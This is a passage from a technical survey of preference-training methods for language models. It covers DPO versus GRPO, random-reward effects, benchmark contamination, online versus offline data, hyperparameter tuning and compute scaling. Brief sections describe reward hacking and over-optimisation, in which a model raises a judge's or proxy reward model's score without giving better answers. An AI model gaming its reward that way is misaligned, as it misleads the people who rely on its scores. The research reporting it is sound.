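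Answering in code helps only some models. When Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points without any training, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 21.6. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4. A training method that happened to encourage code would therefore seem to work very well on the first model and very badly on the other two.

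However, using code more often can't explain the whole gain. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code for every problem and kept the 60.9% accuracy it has when using code, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues mention that training can change other habits, for example by making the model repeat text less.

### Why a coin toss can change a model at all

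GRPO compares each reward with the average for its group, so random rewards push an answer's probability up as often as down, and on average these pushes should cancel. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping prevents this. Clipping is a safeguard that blocks further updates to a token once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction.

With a common clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 would reach the upper limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops an upward push. It stops downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.1, clipping can stop pushes in both directions, at 0.12 and 0.08. Over many random updates, tokens that the model already favours tend to gain.

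When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, although results varied widely and some runs still improved by chance. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but they found that predictability alone doesn't improve its scores. In their account, random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

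### The contamination objection

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly despite the missing text. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that model completed none of the problems word for word.

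Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic expressions, which it can't have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen recall answers from pretraining.

The size of the gain is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's usual chat template lowered the untrained model's score considerably, so some of the apparent learning is recovery from a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues reported that training with random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 70.8%, a gain of 21.4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 64.3%, which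 would reduce the gain to 6.5 points.

Contamination isn't the full explanation either. Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems, and random rewards still raised one OLMo 2 checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points, with four of the eight runs finishing between 59% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic across twelve checkpoints from the same late phase of pretraining. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the cause an open question, because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

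### The same answers, different learners

Mao and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the starting model better than any of the comparisons above. They took one checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B at the end of its main pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and another after 5 billion more tokens of carefully selected text, an increase of about 0.1%. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, which were given random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each, keeping the answers and rewards fixed throughout, as in offline preference training.

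| Answers written by | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

With the same data and algorithm, the later checkpoint gained several times as much as the earlier one. The model and the data also interact. Changing only the model being trained added 3.9 points and changing only the answers it was trained on added 2.3, but changing both added 13.1. The averages are imprecise because the runs varied enormously, with one climbing from 13.5% to 80%.

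### Testing a loss on one model family

These findings affect how to interpret the mathematics comparisons in earlier sections, many of which used Qwen. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, so some of the improvement from preference losses on that benchmark may come from better recall of memorised problems. This needn't change how the losses rank, since they all start from the same memorised material. But it could favour a loss that strengthens what the model already tends to write, and that advantage would disappear on a model with different tendencies or without the leaked problems in its training data.

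The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. The equivalent for preference losses would be to shuffle the labels, so that each answer in a pair is equally likely to count as chosen. With $m = \beta\rho_\theta$, the average DPO loss on a pair is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

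This is lowest at $m = 0$, where training starts, so the DPO gradient there is zero on average. ORPO's SFT term would still train the model to imitate both answers. If ORPO kept most of its gain with shuffled labels, most of that gain would come from the answers in the dataset rather than the preferences between them.

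## Does it matter whether the model trains on its own fresh answers?

In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, one OLMo checkpoint gained about three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on those of a nearly identical earlier checkpoint. Which model produces the answers also matters in preference training, but this factor is hard to classify as part of either the loss or the data. Online training changes the answers used to compute the loss, while the formula can stay the same.

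DPO can run online. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or an answer checker scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The developer updates the model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, then repeats the process. Because online and offline DPO use the same loss, the loss can't explain a difference in their results, as it could if offline DPO were compared with PPO.

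### What a fixed dataset leaves open

DPO's loss on a pair depends only on the probabilities of its two answers. Training affects the probabilities of all other answers indirectly, through shared parameters, and the loss doesn't measure those changes. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which A is preferred to B.

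| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A model that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the model gives A and B probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b=0$, so a model that never writes B can minimise the loss while writing C 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that model, because the reference model never writes C, so the KL penalty would be infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that, with exact optimisation, every model PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but the reverse isn't true.

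The ambiguity arises because C is missing from the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum if every answer has some chance of appearing in the pairs. No real dataset comes close to meeting this condition for long answers.

Training can also make the model's answers less like those in its dataset. Suppose a model learns from goldfish poems to start every sentence with g, but also begins to repeat lines. If the models that wrote the dataset never repeated themselves, no rejected answer contains this fault, so further passes over the data won't correct it. In online training, the next batch would include the repetitive poems, and the reward model could give them lower scores.

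Indirect effects can also be good. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, each described by two numerical features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and all three start equally likely. Suppose the only pair in the data has the second answer beating the first. Training lowers the first weight and raises the second, and after each changes by 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Both answers in the data have become less likely, while the third, which isn't in the data, has become twice as likely. That is the right result if people like the third answer best, but not if the trend doesn't continue, as when Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three bold headings over two and got 81.

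### The coverage argument

Song and colleagues express the problem as a condition on the reference model. The reference covers another model with constant $C$ if no answer is more than $C$ times as probable under that model as under the reference. Global coverage requires a single $C$ that works for every possible model. The 40-token answer in the earlier example had a log-probability of −42 under the reference, so covering a model that always wrote it would require a $C$ of $e^{42}$, or about $1.7\times10^{18}$. Local coverage only concerns models within a set KL divergence of the reference, so its constant is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller.

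DPO's shortfall from the best possible model is provably at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the global constant and $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward on the reference model's answers. RLHF has the same bound with the local constant instead. The local constant is enough because RLHF computes its KL penalty on the model's own answers, which keeps the divergence below $2R/\beta$ if the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$.

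Their proof that DPO needs global coverage also uses three answers. Suppose that the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and that people like A and B equally, so the best model is the reference itself. Now suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both A and B. With $\beta=0.1$, each probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% has to go to C, which nobody has rated. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards, where the errors cancel. But the model's KL divergence from the reference is now infinite.

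The divergence is infinite only if the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero, which real language models don't do. If the probability were one in a million, the divergence would be about 1, and the harm would depend on how bad C is. So the theorem shows that offline DPO lacks a guarantee, not that it will fail. RLHF's guarantee also requires a local constant that isn't too large, and Song and colleagues note that in principle it can be exponentially large.

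HyPO keeps the offline DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh answers from the model, which need no labels. On TL;DR summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49, averaged over three seeds. Some of the benefit of online training therefore seems to come from keeping the model near its reference, which doesn't require new judgements of quality.

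### Early comparisons

Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming. They traced much of PPO's success to its implementation, including large batches and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the model being trained. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO did better than DPO. These comparisons can't separate the effect of fresh answers from the effects of the loss or the tuning.

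Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained T5 models online and offline with the same loss, IPO, on four public preference datasets. At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, online training reached higher peak performance on all four, with the largest leads on summarisation and helpfulness. They pooled results from many settings for offline training but used a single set for online training, which favoured offline training. However, online training used more compute because it also had to generate answers and train a preference model.

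They found that neither wider coverage nor better answers in the fixed dataset explained the gap, and that it persisted with larger models and a different kind of loss. Models trained offline were better at identifying the preferred answer in a pair, but they wrote worse answers. Offline training did improve when the dataset contained answers similar to those of the starting model.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a similar test with DPO. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR with offline and online DPO, using the same settings and number of updates for both. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human preferences as offline DPO picked the best and worst. Online DPO scored about 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the human data or a small part of it.

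They also replaced the human dataset with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then roughly matched a round of online DPO from the SFT model, presumably because its data came from the model being trained. A further round on fresh answers from the DPO-trained model still improved that model.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the training answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and separately on real user prompts, with a reward model scoring the responses. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the answers, which were scored in the same way. In the "semi-online" runs, they replaced the copy with the current model every 5, 10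 or 100 training updates.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

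(NuminaMath is a set of 1,980 held-out competition-style problems. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks.)

For this starting model, training on fresh answers clearly mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. On NuminaMath, moving from offline to online DPO added 3.2 points, while switching from DPO to GRPO changed the score by 0.8, with standard errors of about half a point. On AlpacaEval 2, the corresponding differences were 23.4 and 3.7 points. On Arena-Hard, GRPO beat online DPO by 3.9 points with GPT-4o as the judge but trailed by 5.1 with an older GPT-4 model, so it is unclear which loss is better on that benchmark.

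The answers didn't have to be completely fresh. On mathematics, refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, and it lets a developer generate answers in large parallel batches. Yao and colleagues' *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives a theoretical reason to expect this, at least for methods like GRPO, which can use older answers if something restrains the updates. On chat, though, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use with the settings chosen for that task.

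Fresh answers also changed which losses helped. Pang and colleagues gained 11.3 points on GSM8K by adding an SFT term to DPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from a similar term in online and semi-online training on mathematics. The term is meant to keep the chosen answers' probabilities from falling, and they point out that these didn't fall much in their runs. Using every correct–incorrect pair in a group instead of one, or adding GRPO's loss to DPO's, also made no substantial difference.

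Online training has its own problems. The models became much less varied in word choice on mathematics, and on chat they wrote longer answers, which the reward model favoured. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also cut the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together avoided this drop, and the model scored 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

### How a reward model can help without new information

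It's odd that training a reward model first should help when it learns from the same pairs as offline DPO. Sampling answers creates no new human judgements, and by the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, the reward model can only lose information from the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same scores, training finds the exact optimum, and the language model can represent that optimum.

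The equivalence between reinforcement learning and offline DPO breaks down, possibly because checking an answer is often easier than writing one. A simple rule can check whether every sentence of a poem starts with g, but writing a good poem that obeys the rule takes planning. A reward model might learn the rule from a few preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that are best under some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search among all language models. This explanation holds only if the true scoring rule is simpler than the best way of writing answers, and if neural networks learn simpler functions from less data.

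Two tests support the idea that online DPO helps because checking a summary is easier than writing one. Its advantage shrank to about a point at most when the summaries were only two words long, which made writing them hardly harder than checking them. The advantage also vanished when the score was the word overlap with a human-written summary, which a checker can't compute without knowing that summary. But other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. And a reward model that can't predict the human summary scores overlap poorly, so training on its scores would help little.

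In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that both networks are flexible enough. They still assume unlimited data, exact optimisation and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
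| Language model can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

Online DPO may still do worse than RLHF when only the language model is too limited. If the reward model is also too limited, but the two models can represent the same scores, offline DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. In these comparisons, online DPO gets fresh labels from the true preferences, so it has information that online DPO with a learned reward model lacks.

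With limited data, DPO can learn less accurately than a reward model even when both networks are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues analyse two-token answers whose score depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, DPO would need about 14 times as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The difference arises because DPO's probability for the first token must reflect both how good the possible second tokens are and how likely the reference model is to write them. A score that depends on a few features can then become one that depends on all of them.

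The faster rate comes from an estimator that is too slow to compute in high dimensions. A practical estimator has a proven rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n is around d^2$ or more, and with that much data the practical rate no longer guarantees a smaller error than DPO's. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, reward models did rank answers better than DPO when data were scarce, and weakening either network had roughly the effects in the table.

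### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

DPO and GRPO scored so similarly online that one might suspect they are the same method. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that they nearly are. Suppose a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), and a share $p$ of a group's answers are right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, $p$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Each right answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Averaged over the group, the update is

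$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar g^{+} - \bar g^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ are the average directions that make right and wrong answers more probable. DPO's gradient has the same form for one right and one wrong answer, but its weight depends on the margin. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result, assuming binary rewards, no clipping and updates to whole answers.

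Pushing each pair in the same direction is a weak kind of equivalence, since DPO and SLiC do that too. The weight each loss gives a pair determines where training stops. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and each comparison gives the winner a reward of 1. Apart from a constant factor, GRPO with two answers pushes A above B with an average strength of 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23, however far ahead A already is. DPO's average push is $0.73-\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin times $\beta$. It also starts at 0.23 but reaches zero at $m=1$, when the model's odds match people's preferences. Only a separate KL penalty can stop GRPO, and Wu and colleagues leave that penalty out of their analysis. The equivalence is closer on mathematics problems, where a right answer always beats a wrong one and neither method has a natural stopping point.

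Their main experiment compared GRPO with 2 and with 16 answers per question, using three models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and two mathematics training sets. They report that two answers retained 98.1% of the performance of 16, with an eighth of the generated answers and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure includes the accuracy the models already had before training. Averaged over models, training sets and benchmarks, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 38.3% with two answers and to 39.4% with 16, so two answers gave about 94% of the gain.

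This is good evidence that GRPO doesn't need large groups, but a comparison of GRPO with itself can't show that DPO would do as well. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this more directly and found online DPO and GRPO about equal on mathematics. Offline DPO scored about 4 points below GRPO on MATH-500, so any equivalence applies only when both methods learn from fresh answers.

Small groups may also struggle with hard questions, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when its answers are all right or all wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends larger groups when a model succeeds less than 10% of the time. At a 5% success rate, a group of two contains both a right and a wrong answer only 9.5% of the time, compared with 56% for a group of 16. Wu and colleagues argue that eight visits to a question with two answers each are as likely to find a right answer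 as one visit with 16. That's true, but in their main experiment the two-answer version generated only an eighth as many answers in total.

### Online preference training in a 2026 recipe

Developers now often combine several kinds of online training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's open recipe for GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with 106 billion parameters. The recipe begins with SFT on 9 million examples, followed by six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. RLHF, with a judge's preferences as the reward, comes last.

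The recipe puts RLHF last because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. A judge of open-ended writing is easier to exploit than a program that checks mathematical results, so the recipe gives the model less time to learn how. This order doesn't protect skills learned in earlier stages, because RLHF updates the same parameters.

RLHF raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the benchmark, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. A judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so some of this gain may reflect features that judges score highly. The model still trailed the original developer's own version, which scored 60.3% on creative writing. Across three tests of web search and difficult questions, RLHF left one score unchanged and lowered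 the others by 0.1 and 2.6 points. These drops were much smaller than the 12 points that Lanchantin and colleagues' model lost in mathematics when it trained only on chat.

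## How much comes from tuning effort and training budget?

A comparison of two losses also compares the effort that went into choosing their settings, such as the learning rate and $\beta$. Imagine two losses that are equally good. For each, the score depends on the settings and follows a normal distribution, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score a researcher can expect to find then rises with the number of settings they try:

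| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 52.5 |
| 9 | 54.5 |
| 27 | 56.0 |

If a new loss is only as good as the baseline, its inventor can still expect to report a 6-point gain by trying 27 settings for it and running the baseline once with average default settings. Repeating the runs would expose a gain that came from lucky training seeds, but it wouldn't expose this one, because the winning settings really are better than the defaults. Only an equally wide search for the baseline would show that the two losses tie.

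*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of comparison common practice. The effect can be much larger than 6 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues raised ASFT's summarisation win rate by 43 points by tuning $\beta$. The problem also occurs outside preference losses. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares ten versions of LoRA on Qwen3 and finds that their accuracies are within 0.84% of each other once each has its own learning rate.

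A researcher can also tilt the comparison against the method they expect to win. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The fine-tuning baseline gets nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each of three problem sets, while GRPO gets a single recipe with no search. Poor tuning of the baseline therefore can't explain a win for GRPO, but a loss would be harder to interpret because GRPO's own settings weren't searched.

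### Three losses across a full search

Ahrabian and colleagues spent about 86,000 GPU-hours comparing DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by the answer's length. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one dataset about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model. These are the results at each loss's best settings:

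| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

SimPO's best model beat DPO's in 51.1% of direct comparisons and lost in 47.5%. The gap was wider between models at the 75th percentile of each method's hyperparameter search, where DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons. Many DPO runs produced no useful improvement over the SFT model. SimPO and LN-DPO also performed better than DPO on average over the whole search.

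The search wasn't quite even. SimPO had 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, compared with five values of $\beta$ for DPO, so the small lead of its best setting over DPO's may come from trying more settings. The averages also depend on the ranges searched. DPO's largest $\beta$ was 50 times its smallest, while SimPO's was only 2.5 times its smallest. DPO did better at low values, so leaving out the two highest would probably have raised its average. SimPO's poor results in Li's experiment with $\beta = 0.1$ suggest that it is robust only within a sensible range.

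Still, a loss that is easy to tune can be the better choice even if its peak is lower. Say that loss A scores 30% with one setting in ten and 20% with the rest, while loss B scores 29% with half of its settings and 20% with the rest. A developer who picks settings at random can expect these best scores:

| Settings tried | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 27.9 |
| 10 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
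| 30 | 29.6 | 29.0 |

Loss A scores higher only after 22 tuning runs. A university group training a small model might manage that many, but few developers of very large models could, and both may have to tune again whenever the data or the starting model changes. If a paper reports only peak scores, loss A would look like the better choice for all of them.

### The ceiling and the speed of reaching it

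One pass over TuluDPO took Llama 3.1 8B about 11 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning can run for thousands of times as long, and the method that leads early may not lead later. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics from an automatic checker. They describe the share of held-out problems that a model solves after $C$ GPU-hours with the curve

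$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Two methods can share a ceiling and reach it at different speeds. These are some of the fitted values:

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
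|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8B model | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run only 15%. Someone who stopped there would pick the smaller batch, although the larger one eventually levels off at a higher performance. The larger model exceeded the 8B model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

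The effect of the loss depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues began with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger upward changes before clipping. Replacing it with GSPO, or with CISPO, which caps the weight of a token's update instead of blocking it, raised the ceiling by a large margin. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61%, a larger gain than most losses in this literature achieve over their baselines.

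They then combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Switching from CISPO back to DAPO left the ceiling within the 2-point margin of error and mainly slowed training ($B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77). Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model either. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and losses like DAPO are sensitive to the mismatch. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter less once other parts of the recipe keep training stable.

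The result also depends on tuning. Changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its ceiling, whereas CISPO performed about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8. Khatri and colleagues accept that a carefully tuned DAPO can reach a similar ceiling, and prefer CISPO partly because it needs less tuning. They found that GSPO was also insensitive to small changes in clipping, but only after they abandoned the clipping scale from its original paper, and some of its runs still collapsed. In Li's experiment CISPO failed numerically, so neither GSPO nor CISPO is stable in every implementation.

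*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) interprets this work as evidence that the data and the answer checker mainly determine the performance ceiling, while the loss mainly affects how fast training approaches it. That fits the final ScaleRL experiments but not the DAPO results, where changing one coefficient of the loss changed the ceiling.

### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

A ceiling is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so its value depends on the type of curve chosen. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it predicted an eventual score of 100%. The curve above predicted 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%.

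Shorter runs may not reveal a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps and fitted both the curve above and a straight line in $\log C$, which has no ceiling. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on 5,000 coding problems levelled off. Predictions were reliable on mathematics but less so on coding and planning. Showing that one loss has a higher ceiling than another therefore requires runs long enough for both curves to flatten.

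The best settings also change with the budget and the difficulty of the data. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of sampled answers between problems, answers per problem and training steps. With small budgets, it was best to sample few answers per problem and take more steps. As the budget grew, the best number of answers per problem rose and then levelled off, and groups of up to 2,048 answers did no better than groups of 512. A KL penalty and a bonus for varied output helped on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. The ranking of two losses at one group size and budget could therefore reverse at another.

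The base model matters at least as much when more compute is used. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower loss at the end of pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the relationship became more consistent as that amount grew. Pretraining loss predicted scores less closely immediately after SFT.

### When more training makes answers worse

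Longer training usually brings a model closer to a ceiling when a program checks its answers, but it can eventually make the model worse when a learned reward model scores them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels and then optimised answers for the proxy's score. Beyond some distance from the starting model, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is called over-optimisation.

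DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much optimisation can also make its models worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summarisation. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as models moved away from the reference model. Some runs with a weak constraint (a small $\beta$) peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so even one epoch, a common default, can be too long.

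They found that a formula from the earlier study fitted these results well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ as constants, the gain in quality is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Under the formula, the gain peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$, where the slope is zero. At $k$ times that distance, the gain is $k(1-\log k)$ of its peak, whatever the constants are. This is 85% of the peak at half the best distance, 61% at twice the best distance, and zero at about 2.7 times. If the formula holds, a developer who is unsure of the best $\beta$ should risk moving the model too little rather than too far.

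Training metrics are a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a model ranked preference pairs and how good its summaries were, and the value of the loss predicted quality no better. Someone therefore has to judge the model's written answers at several points during training.

### Do losses differ at equal distance from the reference?

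If every loss produced the same quality at the same KL divergence, the choice of loss would only determine how far the model moved along a shared curve, which $\beta$ and the length of training also control. This seems roughly true of losses that differ only in the function they apply to DPO's margin. Tang and colleagues found that six such losses reached similar peak quality at similar KL divergences. In the Pythia experiments, DPO and SLiC performed alike. IPO over-optimised less, but it also stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, so it may simply have stopped earlier on much the same curve.

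Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit that applies whatever the loss. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The average gain $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons, at a KL divergence of at most $K$, satisfies

$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ follows from a standard inequality, $\Delta \le K/t + ts^2/2$ for every positive $t$, which is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$. The other part holds because a model can't reliably pick out good answers that the comparisons tell it nothing about. With 60,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the limit stops rising at a divergence of about 7. Moving further can't raise the guaranteed maximum, and it gives the model more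 room to exploit errors in the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers sampled from a fixed model and didn't train one with DPO or any other preference loss. Their result is an upper limit on the gain a loss can achieve at a given distance, but two losses could fall short of that limit by different amounts.

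Answer length is the most likely source of such differences. In the results from Ahrabian and colleagues, SimPO did slightly better than DPO with a KL divergence about 21% lower. KL divergence adds up over tokens, and the lower total came entirely from SimPO's answers being 23% shorter. Per token, the divergence was 0.46 for DPO, 0.47 for SimPO and 0.40 for LN-DPO. Rafailov and colleagues also found that adding a length penalty to DPO changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence. Even after they corrected the win rates for length, the penalised model did better than ordinary DPO at some distances from the reference model and worse close to it.

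## When does the choice of loss change a model's behaviour?

Losses with similar average scores can produce models that behave very differently. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on safe answers written by a larger model, then trained it on preference pairs in which those answers were the chosen ones. A moderation system passed 95.6% of the model's responses to prompts about violence and physical harm after fine-tuning, 63.1% after DPO, and more than 95% after KTO or ORPO on the same data as DPO.

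Changing the loss made a difference of over 30 points here, with the base model, fine-tuning and preference data all fixed. The effect also depended on the base model, since Llama 3.1 8B stayed above 95% with all three losses.

### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

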